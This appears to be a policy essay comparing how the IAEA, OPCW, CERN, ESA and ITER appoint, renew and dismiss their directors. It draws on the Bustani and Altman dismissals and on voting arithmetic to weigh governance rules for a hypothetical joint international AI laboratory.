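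But Article VII puts integrity and competence before national balance, and national balance did not require Grossi to choose Ferapontov over other Russians. Ferapontov's agency had licensed reactors that it had no right to license under international law. Alexander Nikitin, Bellona's nuclear expert, told Digges that presenting the appointment as a routine staff change ignored this. Grossi answered that international officials must act independently of their governments. That rule applies to Ferapontov's work in Vienna, but it does not ensure that Ukraine will trust someone who took part in the dispute over its plant.

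The department's work also raises a commercial problem, because it helps countries start using nuclear power and some of them are potential customers for Rosatom. Nikitin argues that the Kremlin uses Rosatom's foreign projects to gain economic and political influence. A Russian official who advises such countries would have a possible conflict of interest even without instructions from Moscow. The same would be true of an American or French official, whose country also exports reactors, so the Board might do better to write a general rule on such conflicts than to object to one nationality.

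Sybiha's remark about the UN campaign suggests a more serious charge, that Grossi wanted to please a country whose opposition could defeat him. The timing is consistent with that, but there is no public evidence of a bargain, and the ordinary distribution of posts explains the choice at least as well. The straw poll held two weeks after his note does not settle the question. Three permanent members opposed Grossi, but the leaked totals do not show how Russia voted or why other members turned against him.

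Grossi is subject to the Board's control, so it could have told him to choose somebody else, but it does not appear to have tried. Many of its members may have disliked the appointment without wanting a public fight over a power that the director has always had. A motion to block it could also have encouraged other governments to contest candidates from countries they opposed. CERN's Council votes on every senior appointment, which avoids this problem but lets governments bargain over each post.

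### Public warnings without a Board vote

Nikitin also accuses the IAEA of "practical non-intervention" at Ukraine's occupied nuclear sites. The agency cannot make an army leave a power plant, so it is fairer to judge it by how it has used its ability to speak. On 8 November 2026 Zaporizhzhia lost all outside electricity for the 27th time since the war began. The plant's six reactors are shut down, but their fuel still needs cooling. After the power line was restored, the agency warned that the plant had less diesel left for its emergency generators, ABC News reported.

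The director can issue a warning like this without a resolution or a majority. It also carries more weight than the same statement from Kyiv or Moscow, because each accuses the other of shelling the plant. The director's reputation for impartiality is therefore useful in practice, and Ferapontov's appointment may have damaged that reputation in Ukraine even if the appointment changes nothing in the agency's reports.

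The director's freedom to speak has limits. Article VII forbids the director and staff to disclose industrial secrets and other confidential information they learn through their work. A government that lets inspectors into a sensitive plant expects them to describe its nuclear material without publishing its designs. An organisation that tested companies' AI models would need a similar rule, but one that left its director free to announce that a model was dangerous.

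### How an inspectorate differs from a laboratory

The IAEA's director-general mainly judges what others do with nuclear technology, whereas the head of a joint AI lab would be developing AI. The IAEA does run eight laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, but they support its services to member states and do not compete to build the world's most advanced reactors. Its record is therefore of little help with research decisions such as CERN's closure of LEP.

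The difference also affects how far a council should trust its director. Grossi has no personal stake in whether Iran's records are consistent, but an AI lab's director who reports that the lab's own model is safe is judging work on which their reputation depends. Member states would have good reason to value a report like Grossi's more than the lab director's.

A laboratory might adapt Article XII's rule for the agency's own work. Inspectors must check that the agency's own operations meet its health and safety standards and do not serve military purposes, and the agency must immediately correct any fault they find. But the inspectors work for the director-general, who may be responsible for the operation they are criticising. At an AI lab, a safety team might find that a nearly finished model could help someone make a biological weapon. If its report went only to the director, the council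 would depend on the person with the most to lose from a delay to pass on the warning. The team could instead send its findings to the director and the council at the same time.

The founders of the IAEA also expected it to manage nuclear material as well as carry out inspections. Under Article IX, member states can give it uranium and plutonium for peaceful projects. The Board decides how to use the material, and the country that supplied it cannot reserve it for a particular project. The agency must also spread its stores so that no country or region holds too much. This part of its work has remained small, but a joint AI lab could adopt a similar rule that members cannot reserve the processor time they contribute for particular projects.

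Article IX of the IAEA Statute has the Board decide how members' contributions are used. An AI lab would probably have to give that decision to its director. Governments can take months over a shipment of uranium, but researchers may need to reassign processors within hours.

In September 2026, 21 countries proposed a verification body whose director would report on models built by companies and governments. The countries that built the most powerful models would probably insist on seats on its board. Like Grossi, the director would then have to report on the governments that decide whether to renew the appointment.

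## Two dismissals: the OPCW in 2002 and OpenAI in 2023

José Bustani, who ran the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), appears to have been the first head of an international organisation whom member states voted out mid-term. Although the OPCW's treaty, like the IAEA's Statute, has no procedure for dismissing a director-general, Bustani's removal in April 2002 was permanent. In November 2023 the board of the AI company OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board clearly had the power to do so, but within five days it agreed to take him back.

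### The complaints against Bustani

The OPCW checks that countries destroy their chemical weapons and inspects chemical plants. All its members meet in a Conference, and 41 of them sit on an Executive Council. The Conference appoints the director-general for four years on the Council's recommendation, and can renew the appointment once.

Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, took office in May 1997. In May 2000, a year before his first term ended, the Conference reappointed him by acclamation for a second term that would run until May 2005. The United States supported him. The OPCW later argued that some members already had doubts about his management and had accepted him only because there was no other candidate.

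In early 2002 the United States began seeking Bustani's removal. The State Department accused him of mismanaging money, demoralising the staff and ignoring the Council. It pointed out that the OPCW could carry out only 55% of its planned inspections that year. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger 2002) reports that, according to an American official, the last straw was his attempt to get rid of his Australian deputy, John Gee.

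Bustani blamed the lack of inspections on member states, which he said had underfunded the organisation for three years. Douglas Scott, the president of a Canadian disarmament group, attributed about a quarter of the American complaints to the inadequate budget, which he blamed largely on the United States. Trevor Findlay, who directed a research centre on arms verification in London, called the American campaign "ham fisted" but thought the OPCW's management and openness needed much improvement. Both opinions appear in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002).

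Member states other than the United States also complained about Bustani. A British minister told Parliament that in February 2001 the British ambassador and other large contributors had protested to him about his cuts to inspections (Hansard, 2002). In April they asked him for proof that he had corrected weaknesses in financial control.

### Bustani's account of Iraq

Bustani believed the real reason was Iraq. In a 2013 interview in the Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*, he said that Iraq had indicated in late 2001 that it wanted to join the chemical weapons treaty. OPCW inspectors planned to visit in January 2002. His experts had told him that Iraq's chemical weapons no longer existed, so inspectors would have found nothing and undermined the American case for war.

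John Bolton, the State Department official who led the campaign, ridiculed this explanation and said that Bustani had thought of it only after the invasion of March 2003. Bolton was wrong about the timing. An unnamed State Department official was already dismissing the same claim as "silly" in March 2002, as Disarmament Diplomacy reported at the time. In its own list of complaints, the State Department also accused Bustani of seeking an "inappropriate role" in Iraq.

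The most convincing account comes from Avis Bohlen, who was Bolton's deputy. She told the Associated Press in 2005 that removing Bustani had not been Bolton's idea, but that he "leaped on it enthusiastically" and decided because of Iraq that Bustani had to go (Sun Journal). Her account fits both the earlier British complaints and the American ones about Iraq. Several governments were unhappy with Bustani's management, and the issue of Iraq probably turned that unhappiness into a campaign to dismiss him.

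### Pressure on Brazil, Bustani and the budget

The United States first tried to avoid a vote. With Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, it approached Brazil, hoping that Bustani's own government would withdraw him. The treaty forbids member states to influence the director-general in this way, and Brazil refused. Its representative explained that Bustani was on leave from the foreign service and did not answer to any government (de Araujo Castro, 2002, *Statement by Ambassador Luiz Augusto de Araujo Castro*). Bolton then went to The Hague and asked Bustani to resign, offering him what he later called "a gracious and dignified exit".

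The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget and hinted that it would withhold the rest of that year's dues if Bustani stayed. Diplomats said it also warned that Japan and others might do the same. The United States and Japan together provided almost half of the budget. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), Bustani put the American contribution at €12 million, half of it already paid, and asked the other members whether the remaining €6 million was too high a price for the organisation's independence. The other members could have covered that sum for one year, but not easily every year.

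The threat of dismissal seems to have affected Bustani's conduct before anyone voted on it. The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the Conference on 21 April that Bustani had sent the United States a private proposal on 5 April (Mahley, in *Statements to CWC Special Session, April 21*). Bustani was prepared to replace Gee with an American chosen by Washington if the two sides could make the session unnecessary. Also on 5 April, he had written to all the members' foreign ministers that he would not give large contributors special treatment. Mahley wanted to discredit Bustani, but he was quoting from a document. If he quoted it fairly, the threat had led a director who valued his independence to offer a senior post to the country making the threat.

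### A vote in which abstentions helped the motion

On 22 March 2002 the Executive Council voted on an American motion of no confidence that called on Bustani to resign. Seventeen members supported it, five opposed it and 18 abstained. The motion needed two-thirds of all 41 members, so it failed.

The United States then gathered the support of a third of the membership, enough to call a special session of the Conference. On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani with immediate effect by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) lists Japan, India and most of the EU among the supporters. Brazil, China, Russia, Mexico, Cuba, Iran and Belarus voted against, and France abstained.

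The Conference decides matters of substance by two-thirds of the members present and voting, not counting abstentions. Before the vote, Bustani's assistant had said that dismissal would need two-thirds of the whole membership, and under that rule Bustani would have kept his post.

| Way of counting | Votes needed | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council motion, two-thirds of all 41 members | 28 | 17 | Failed |
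| Conference decision, two-thirds of votes for and against | 37 | 48 | Passed |
| Conference decision if abstentions had counted | 66 | 48 | Would have failed |
| Conference decision if it had needed two-thirds of all 145 members | 97 | 48 | Would have failed |

The Council's motion would have passed easily under the Conference's rule, with 17 of 22 votes. In the Conference, 25 opposing votes would have saved Bustani, so 18 of the 43 abstaining states could have kept him in office by voting no. De Araujo Castro had warned them that abstaining would in practice support the motion. Abstention may have suited some of these governments, since it let them avoid endorsing the dismissal without risking the American money.

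Unpaid dues also kept about 15 of the 113 states at the session from voting, according to the Sun Journal. A state loses its vote only when its debt reaches about two years of its own contributions. The United States could therefore have withheld €6 million and still voted, while poorer countries that owed far less in total could not vote.

The treaty did not clearly settle whether the Conference could dismiss a director, although each side was certain of its answer. The OPCW's legal adviser had concluded in March that it could not (OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002)). The treaty sets a four-year term, protects the director's independence and does not mention early dismissal, and members who disliked Bustani could have refused to renew his term in 2000. The opposing argument was that the Conference is the OPCW's highest body, with broad authority over its work, and must be able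 to act when it loses confidence in the director. Mahley said that the United States did not want to set a precedent, but a vote to dismiss the director would set one regardless of what the United States intended.

### Judgment 2232

Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, a court in Geneva that hears employment disputes for many international organisations. He asked it to annul his dismissal and award him his pay for the rest of his term, plus €1 million for the harm he had suffered. The tribunal ruled in his favour in July 2003, in *Judgment No. 2232*.

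#### Whether the judges could hear the case

The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction, for three reasons. It had accepted the tribunal's authority only over disputes with staff members, and the staff reported to Bustani. His dismissal was a political decision by the organisation's highest body, not an administrative one. He had also not gone through the internal appeals council, as staff had to do before approaching the tribunal.

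The judges rejected the argument about Bustani's status because the treaty lists the director-general among the international officials who may not take instructions from governments. He also received many of the same benefits as senior staff. They held that ending one official's appointment early is an administrative decision, "even if it is based on political considerations". They also pointed out that going through the appeals council would have been absurd, because Bustani would have had to challenge a decision of the Conference before a body set up under his own authority, and his successor would have made the final ruling.

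This reasoning is weakest in treating the head of an organisation much like any other employee. *Casenote*, a legal commentary on the ruling, stresses that a director-general is more than an employee. Governments also choose a director to lead, and they may have good reasons to replace one they no longer trust, even if that director has broken no rule. The judges answered that a fixed term loses its value if the appointing body can end it whenever it changes its mind.

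#### Independence and the remedy

The tribunal found that the United States had called the special session properly. But it found the reasons in the Conference's decision "extremely vague", because the decision cited only a lack of confidence in Bustani. The judges ruled that letting the body that appoints a director also dismiss one in its "unfettered discretion" would expose officials to political pressure. They accepted that grave misconduct might justify dismissal in exceptional cases, but even then the director would have to be able to mount a defence before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had answered the accusations before the governments about to vote on them, but the judges did not consider that enough.

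The tribunal annulled the dismissal. It awarded Bustani €50,000 for moral injury, €5,000 in costs, and his salary until May 2005, minus what the OPCW had paid him when he left. The OPCW was paying his successor a net base salary of about $143,000 a year, according to the OPCW's *Terms of Appointment of the Director-General* (2002). At that rate, the three years and three weeks Bustani had lost would come to about $440,000 before allowances and deductions.

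CERN, ITER and the IAEA send their staff disputes to the same tribunal. Unlike the OPCW's treaty, CERN's convention expressly lets the Council dismiss the director-general, so the ruling does not settle what would happen in a dismissal there. But the ruling's language is broad enough that a dismissed director-general could argue that the Council owed them specific reasons and a fair hearing.

### What the ruling could not undo

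Bustani did not ask for his job back. The Conference had appointed Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina as his successor in July 2002, a year before the judges ruled. Reinstating Bustani would have meant removing Pfirter, who had a valid four-year term.

The ruling also did little to discourage another such campaign. The OPCW had to pay the damages, so all its members shared the cost, including Brazil, which had voted against the dismissal. The United States paid only its usual share. The whole award was much smaller than the €6 million that Washington had hinted it would withhold.

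Member states also disputed the payment. In October 2003 the Conference only "noted" the judgment and told its lawyers to seek a settlement with Bustani. It reserved the right to ask the tribunal to reconsider the damages if the talks failed (OPCW's *Report of the Eighth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2003)). Brazil said that international law required immediate payment. The American ambassador rejected this, and Canada questioned whether the tribunal had jurisdiction, according to a diplomatic cable, US Embassy The Hague's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2003).

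Member states did not write a clear rule on dismissal after the episode. Pfirter's terms of appointment let him resign on six months' notice but did not mention dismissal. The Executive Council was still using those terms to adjust the director-general's pay in March 2026 (OPCW's *Adjustment to the Director-General's Gross Salary* (2026)).

### Altman's dismissal and return

OpenAI's board had much clearer authority over its chief executive. In 2023 OpenAI was a non-profit that controlled a profit-making company. Investors could earn limited returns from the company, but the non-profit's board ran it and owed its main duty to OpenAI's mission of developing AI to benefit humanity. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, much of it as computing power, but had no seat on the board.

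A majority of OpenAI's six-member board could dismiss the chief executive. On Friday 17 November 2023, the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, dismissed Sam Altman. The other two members were Altman and the chair, Greg Brockman. OpenAI announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors gave no examples, and Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. The board also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day.

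Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed for Altman's return. The board instead appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. On Monday more than 500 employees signed a letter threatening to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the board reinstated them and resigned. Soon more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed, including Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone at OpenAI.

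The board gave way late on Tuesday, and Altman returned as chief executive. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined. Altman did not immediately regain his board seat, and he agreed to an investigation.

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its authority after a breakdown of trust, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They found that concerns about product safety or the company's finances had not caused the dismissal, and they criticised the directors for acting hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. Altman then rejoined the board. Toner later gave a fuller account of the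 directors' reasons, saying that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from them and that they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. OpenAI did not publish the full report, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge between these accounts.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. Investors now hold ordinary shares, and their profits are no longer capped. At the time, Microsoft owned about 27% and the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, about 26%. The foundation kept the right to appoint and replace the company's directors. A board dismissing a chief executive today would therefore face investors with a much firmer legal position than Microsoft had in 2023.

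### What money and staff can do to a dismissal

In both disputes, the side backed by the largest funder won. The United States wanted Bustani out and could withhold money that the OPCW needed. Microsoft wanted to keep working with Altman and could offer jobs to him and nearly all his colleagues. The legal position mattered less to the outcome. Bustani received compensation, and OpenAI's directors were later found to have acted within their authority.

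A joint AI lab could be vulnerable to both kinds of pressure at once. If one state supplied 40% of the lab's processors and wanted the director gone, it could interrupt a training run within days, which would hurt the lab much faster than late dues hurt the OPCW. Members could weaken such a threat by paying contributions early, keeping a reserve and agreeing in advance who would replace missing money or processors. They could also suspend the vote of any member that stopped contributing during a dispute over the director, instead of waiting for two years of debt to build up.

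Staff are harder to bind, because an AI researcher can usually find another employer within weeks. A director they admire therefore has some protection beyond what a treaty provides, since they could threaten to leave if the council dismissed the director. This could save a good director from an unreasonable council, but also protect one who had misled the council about a dangerous model. The staff might not know what the council knew, particularly if the evidence was secret.

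OpenAI's directors weakened their position by giving employees only a one-sentence accusation against a popular chief executive. To dismiss a lab's director, a council would need evidence it could show to at least the senior researchers, and a successor they respected. A hearing before independent judges, of the kind the tribunal expected in Bustani's case, would help create a record and give people a reason to accept the result. If the council feared that the director might release or hide a dangerous model before the hearing, it could suspend the director on full pay until then.

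The lab would also need to keep legal and physical control of its models. The employees' threat to leave OpenAI was credible partly because Microsoft already had rights to use much of OpenAI's technology and owned the computers it ran on. Researchers who left a joint lab would take their knowledge with them, but they would be less dangerous rivals if they had to train a new model from scratch. A lab with a private partner could use the partnership agreement to bar the partner from hiring the lab's staff as a group during a dispute over the director, though courts in some countries might refuse to enforce such a clause.

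A company is an imperfect guide to how staff in a treaty organisation would behave. Many OpenAI employees held shares or other financial interests in the company, and Altman's dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of their shares that valued it at about $86 billion. A lab owned by states would probably have no shares to sell, so its researchers would lose less if a director left. But they might also earn much less than they could elsewhere, and so need little encouragement to leave. The OPCW's inspectors are no better a guide, because no rival organisation was waiting to hire all of them.

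Governments also cannot leave a treaty organisation as easily as investors can sell shares, and they have more reason to compromise. The states that dismissed Bustani still needed the OPCW to inspect one another's chemical plants, and three months later they agreed on his successor by acclamation. Members of a joint AI lab might have less reason to stay together after such a quarrel if the largest could continue the research alone.

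## How appointment, renewal and removal rules affect loyalty

Member states very rarely dismiss a director-general, though the OPCW's did in 2002. Most organisations have to decide on renewal every few years, and a director who wants another term must keep enough governments satisfied to win that vote. The voting rules determine how many governments that takes, and which ones.

### The rules of the four organisations

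The councils of CERN and ESA decide the length of the director-general's term, whereas the founders of ITER and the IAEA fixed it by treaty. The table draws on CERN's convention, the ITER Agreement as published by the European Commission, the IAEA's Statute, and *Article XII*, the Japanese space agency JAXA's copy of the relevant part of ESA's convention.

| Organisation | Who appoints | Majority for appointment | Term | Renewal | Removal |
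|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Council | Two-thirds of all members | Set by the Council, recently five years | No limit | Two-thirds of all members |
| ESA | Council | Two-thirds of all members | Set by the Council, recently four years | No limit | Two-thirds of all members |
| ITER | Council | All members | Five years | Once, for up to five years, if all members agree | All members |
| IAEA | Board, with the General Conference's approval | Two-thirds of the Board's votes in practice, and more than half of the Conference's | Four years | No limit | No procedure |

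The articles on the director-general in the CERN and ESA conventions do not mention renewal, so a second term is presumably a new appointment that needs the same majority as the first. ITER's members can extend a director's term only once, but the extension can be shorter than five years, so they could give a director they do not fully trust just one more year. The ITER Agreement refers to the director's "replacement" but never to dismissal, so it is unclear whether the Council could remove a director before agreeing on a successor.

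If a vote on renewal fails at CERN or ESA, the Council can postpone the appointment and choose an acting head, with whatever powers it thinks fit. CERN's convention sets no special majority for this, so the usual simple majority probably applies. If so, thirteen of the 25 members could appoint an acting head while the Council continued to debate who should be the permanent director.

### Who can refuse renewal and who can prevent removal

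If an organisation has *n* members with one vote each and a decision needs *q* votes in favour, the blocking minority is *n* − *q* + 1. Two-thirds of CERN's 25 members is 16.7, so a decision needs 17 votes, and 25 − 17 + 1 = 9 members can block it. The next table applies the same calculation to the other organisations and assumes that every member votes.

| Organisation | Members voting | Votes needed for renewal | Opponents who can refuse renewal | Supporters who can prevent removal |
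|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | 25 | 17 | 9 | 9 |
| ESA | 23 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| ITER | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| IAEA Board | 35 | 24 | 12 | 18, or 12 if removal also needs two-thirds |

At CERN, ESA and ITER, the same number of states can block a director's renewal or removal. The director leaves at the end of the term if a renewal vote fails, but stays in office if a removal vote fails.

A CERN director with 9 to 16 supporters therefore cannot be removed but also cannot win another term. The same is true at ESA with 8 to 15 supporters, and at ITER with one to six. The range widens as the required majority rises. If CERN needed only 13 of its 25 members for both decisions, the range would disappear, because the 13 supporters needed to block removal would also be enough to win another term.

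CERN and ESA require the votes of two-thirds of all members, so a state that abstains helps a director who faces removal and harms one who seeks renewal. The IAEA's Board counts only the votes cast, and its quorum is 24, two-thirds of its members. If the Board treated a dismissal as an ordinary decision, 13 governors could in theory remove the director-general at a meeting of 24, although few governors would stay away from such a meeting.

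### An AI laboratory with twelve members

Unequal contributions complicate the calculation. Suppose a joint AI lab has 12 member states. State A pays 28% of the budget, state B 20%, state C 16%, and the other nine 4% each. The lab could apply one of four rules to both renewal and removal.

| Rule | Needed for renewal | Enough to prevent removal |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of all members | 7 states | 6 states |
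| Two-thirds of all members | 8 states | 5 states |
| Two-thirds of votes weighted by contribution | 67 of 100 votes | 34 of 100 votes |
| All members | 12 states | 1 state |

Under a simple majority, seven of the nine smaller states can renew the director against the wishes of A, B and C, which together pay 64% of the budget. Under the two-thirds rule, eight can. The vote would be valid, but A, B and C could respond by paying late or leaving, so a sensible director would not rely on it. Those three states also cannot block a director's removal by themselves. They need three allies under a simple majority and two under the two-thirds rule.

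Weighted voting changes whom the director must please. Any two of the large funders hold at least 36 votes, enough to block the director's renewal or removal. If B and C oppose the director, the other ten states have only 64 votes and cannot renew the term. State A cannot block alone, but it can with any two smaller states. The smaller states can block without a large funder only if all nine vote together.

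A director at this lab would need support from at least two of the three large funders. A director with all three would also need one smaller state for a majority, one with only A and B would need five, and one with only B and C would need eight. The smaller states would therefore matter most when the large funders disagreed.

The founders could also require both tests, so that renewal needed the votes of eight states that together pay at least two-thirds of the budget. Either five states of any size or two large funders could then block renewal. This is fairer to both groups, but if the same rule applied to removal, either group could keep a bad director in office.

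Renewal and removal can use different rules, however. If renewal required both tests and removal required only the votes of seven of the 12 states, a director would need broad support to win a second term, but two friendly funders could not block a dismissal during the first. The drawback would be less security for the director, since seven small states that together contribute 28% of the budget could dismiss a director whom all the large funders wanted to keep.

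### How unanimity changes during a term

Under unanimity, a director's position weakens greatly over the term. Suppose the 12-member lab adopted ITER's rule and a five-year term. In the second year, the director could resist 11 governments as long as the twelfth remained friendly. That protection might be valuable if the 11 wanted to release an unsafe model, but it would also help a director who had hidden a failed safety test from them.

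By the fourth year, the director would need all 12 votes to stay. State C could demand a contract for its own computing company in exchange for its vote, and the support of the other 11 members would not be enough to keep the director in office. Under a two-thirds rule, C would have to find four other members with a similar complaint to block renewal. Unanimity therefore makes a director hard to dismiss but lets each member bargain separately over renewal. A director who plans to leave after one term is still hard to dismiss and does not need to bargain for renewal.

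Deciding early on renewal can reduce the pressure late in a director-general's term, as it did when ESA renewed Josef Aschbacher's mandate. But the council then has less evidence about the director-general's work, and the bargaining still happens, only earlier.

### What studies of international organisations have found

There is little direct evidence on how these rules affect a director's behaviour. *Glass Ceilings, Glass Walls, and Glass Cliffs* studies gender bias in appointments, using data on 2,030 heads of 400 intergovernmental organisations from 1966 to 2019. It notes that nobody had previously recorded such leaders' characteristics systematically. *Measuring the Influence of Executive Heads in International Organizations* (Takahashi, Suzuki and Yukawa, 2022) proposes using biographies to estimate each head's influence. Most other research concerns the independence of whole organisations.

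#### Formal and actual independence

*The Independence of International Organizations* (Haftel and Thompson, 2006) identifies features of an institution's design that free it from state control and sets rules for scoring them. It applies these scores to regional integration arrangements, such as trade blocs, and uses regressions to test why some are more independent than others. The scores let readers compare treaties, but two organisations with the same score can give their directors very different amounts of freedom in practice.

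In *Beyond Institutional Design*, Lall measured the difference between formal and actual independence in 53 organisations, most of which work in fields such as development, health and humanitarian aid. He surveyed the heads of all 53 between 2013 and 2015. His index of actual independence covers who proposes policies, drafts the budget and prepares the governing body's agenda, whether that body decides by majority, and how much money comes from sources other than states. He scored the same features from each organisation's written rules to measure formal independence.

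The correlation between formal and actual independence was weak, at 0.35, so formal rules accounted for only about 12% of the variation in actual independence. Lall calls the correlation statistically insignificant, although one of that size would normally be significant in a sample of 53.

Lall also compared both indices with performance ratings that five governments (Australia, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden) gave the organisations. Organisations with more actual independence had significantly better ratings on five of his six overall measures, while formal independence had no significant relation to any of them. The World Food Programme, for example, had one of the highest ratings and the Food and Agriculture Organization one of the lowest, although the two have similar memberships, governing bodies and staff numbers.

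These results support giving officials more freedom, but they do not prove that freedom improves performance, because governments may interfere less with an organisation that already works well. The heads also described their own independence. Lall checked a fifth of the answers with a second senior official and found no discrepancies, though that official worked for the same organisation. Neither index includes the rules for appointing or dismissing the head, so the study cannot show whether a five-year term would suit a joint AI lab better than a nine-year one.

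Lall's later book, *Making International Institutions Work* (2023), adds case studies of food and health organisations. He argues that formal rules give officials limited protection against powerful states. Officials get more protection from outside partners that will defend the organisation, such as charities and companies, and from tasks that governments find hard to monitor.

Training a frontier model is hard to monitor, which gives a lab's officials an information advantage over its member states. Lall thinks this kind of advantage improves performance, because international officials usually want their organisation to succeed, while states are often tempted to use the organisation for narrow national ends. His examples are organisations that deliver food or vaccines, where failures eventually become visible. An AI lab's director could use the same advantage to hide a dangerous result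 from the council, so the lab's founders should be more careful than Lall's findings alone would suggest.

#### The political views of IMF leaders

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, offers better evidence on individual leaders. *Partisan Technocrats* (Copelovitch and Rickard, 2021) examines the labour policy conditions attached to three decades of IMF loans, such as demands that a borrower cut public wages or make it easier to dismiss workers. Loans made under left-wing managing directors had fewer and milder conditions of this kind, after allowing for other factors. The effect appeared to be independent of the wishes of the United States, the IMF's most powerful member.

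Copelovitch and Rickard suggest two reasons. Managing directors may act on their beliefs, and they may also fear that governments will refuse them a second term if they turn out differently than expected. Both reasons predict the same behaviour, so the study cannot show how much the hope of renewal matters. Comparing directors who wanted another term with those who did not would help, but only a handful of people have led the IMF since the 1970s. Copelovitch and Rickard also avoid claiming that a director's politics caused the difference in loans.

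The IMF's managing director chairs the board that approves loans, while CERN's director-general has no vote in its Council. Even so, the finding suggests that member states influence a director most when they choose one. If the founders of an AI lab appointed a researcher who had argued for years that safety tests were excessive, later banning the director from taking outside instructions would do little to change their decisions.

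The same may be true further down the organisation. *Do International Bureaucrats Matter?* (Kennard and Stanescu, 2020) argues that states may still interfere with officials after giving them authority, but that individual officials should have their own effect on policy where the institution's other features make non-interference credible. *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations* (Lang, Wellner and Kentikelenis, 2024) extends the argument about IMF leaders to staff, whose political leanings can also influence the policies they design. A council that chooses its director carefully but not its head of safety testing could neglect an equally important appointment.

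#### The delegates who judge the director

Renewal also depends on whom governments send to vote. Arias, Carnegie and Clark (2026), in *Politicizing the Global Bureaucracy*, collected the professional backgrounds of more than 1,600 senior officials posted to the UN system between 1950 and 2022, concentrating on national ambassadors. Populist governments were more likely than others to send under-qualified people with close party ties. Almost all of the effect came from powerful countries, probably because weaker ones need the influence that a skilled diplomat brings.

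The study concerns ambassadors, not heads of organisations, but it is a warning for a lab whose largest funder has a weighted vote. A delegate chosen for loyalty might know little about AI and depend on the director to explain every technical question, yet still vote on the director's renewal exactly as their government instructed.

#### Judges who can seek another term

International judges are in some ways a better comparison, because courts have tried both renewable and single terms. Erik Voeten studied dissents at the European Court of Human Rights in *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008). He found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to side with their own government when it was a party to the case, but no evidence that judges systematically favoured countries with a similar culture or the same allies. The court's judges served renewable six-year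 terms at the time. Since a reform in 2010 they have served a single nine-year term.

*The Judicial Trilemma*, a 2017 article by Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack, argues that states want judges to be independent, accountable through reappointment, and transparent about how they voted, but that a court can fully have only two of these. If judges need another term and their votes are public, governments can punish them for particular rulings. The EU's Court of Justice has renewable terms but keeps its judges' votes secret, while the European Court of Human Rights publishes votes but no longer allows a second term.

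The EU court shields its judges by issuing joint rulings that keep individual votes secret, but a director-general cannot have the same anonymity because everyone knows who runs the laboratory. If the director cancels a project that matters to France, French officials will know whom to blame when the term comes up for renewal. That leaves a choice between a renewable term, which member states can use to reward the director, and a single term, which they cannot extend.

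### A single long term

A director who cannot serve twice has no reason to trade decisions for reappointment votes. A single term also avoids the problem with unanimous renewal, which is that any member can demand a concession in return for its consent. The term would have to be long enough for the director to plan and finish something, perhaps seven years.

A single term makes it harder to replace a weak director. If the council realises after two years that it has chosen badly, it can appoint someone else three years later under a renewable five-year term, but under a single nine-year term it must wait seven years or attempt a dismissal. A single term would also make the lab lose a good director at the end of it, even if every member wanted that person to stay.

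A director's knowledge can also go out of date. The best person to run a lab that trains language models might no longer be the best if the field moved to a different method after four years. The founders could arrange an independent review halfway through the term, with published findings, so that the director and the council would know what needed to change. But if the council could use the review to end the term by an ordinary vote, the director would in effect face a renewal decision at that point.

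### Removal for stated causes only

A treaty could allow dismissal only for listed reasons, such as corruption, serious illness, a grave breach of security or hiding a safety failure from the council. Governments that merely disliked a decision would then have to wait for the director's term to end. The tribunal that ruled in Bustani's favour said a director facing dismissal for misconduct should have a hearing before an independent body.

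The drawback is that a bad director may have done nothing legally wrong. Suppose the director spends a year's computing budget on a training method that most senior researchers advised against, and it fails. This is poor judgement, but a lawyer could easily argue that it is not misconduct. Evidence can be a problem too, since proof of a security breach may come from an intelligence agency that refuses to show it to the judges.

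The lab could therefore have separate procedures for misconduct and for a loss of confidence. In the 12-member lab, seven states might be enough to dismiss a director once an independent panel confirmed serious misconduct. A dismissal without misconduct might need nine states and compensation for the rest of the term. Four states could then keep a director in office after bad decisions, but it would take six to do so after confirmed misconduct. Governments would be tempted to present a political complaint as misconduct to use the lower majority, so the panel would need the power to reject weak cases.

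Germany's parliament can vote a chancellor out only by electing a successor at the same time. If a lab copied this rule, states that agreed only in their dislike of the director could not remove the director and leave the lab without a head. But finding a successor might take months, and unless the council could suspend the director, he or she would remain in charge of the models during that time.

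### Open selection

In an open selection, the organisation publishes the requirements, invites candidates from every member state and questions them before all the members. In 2016 the candidates for UN secretary-general took part in public discussions with the General Assembly for the first time. António Guterres won, but despite the public discussions there was still speculation that Russia and China would expect senior posts in return for their support.

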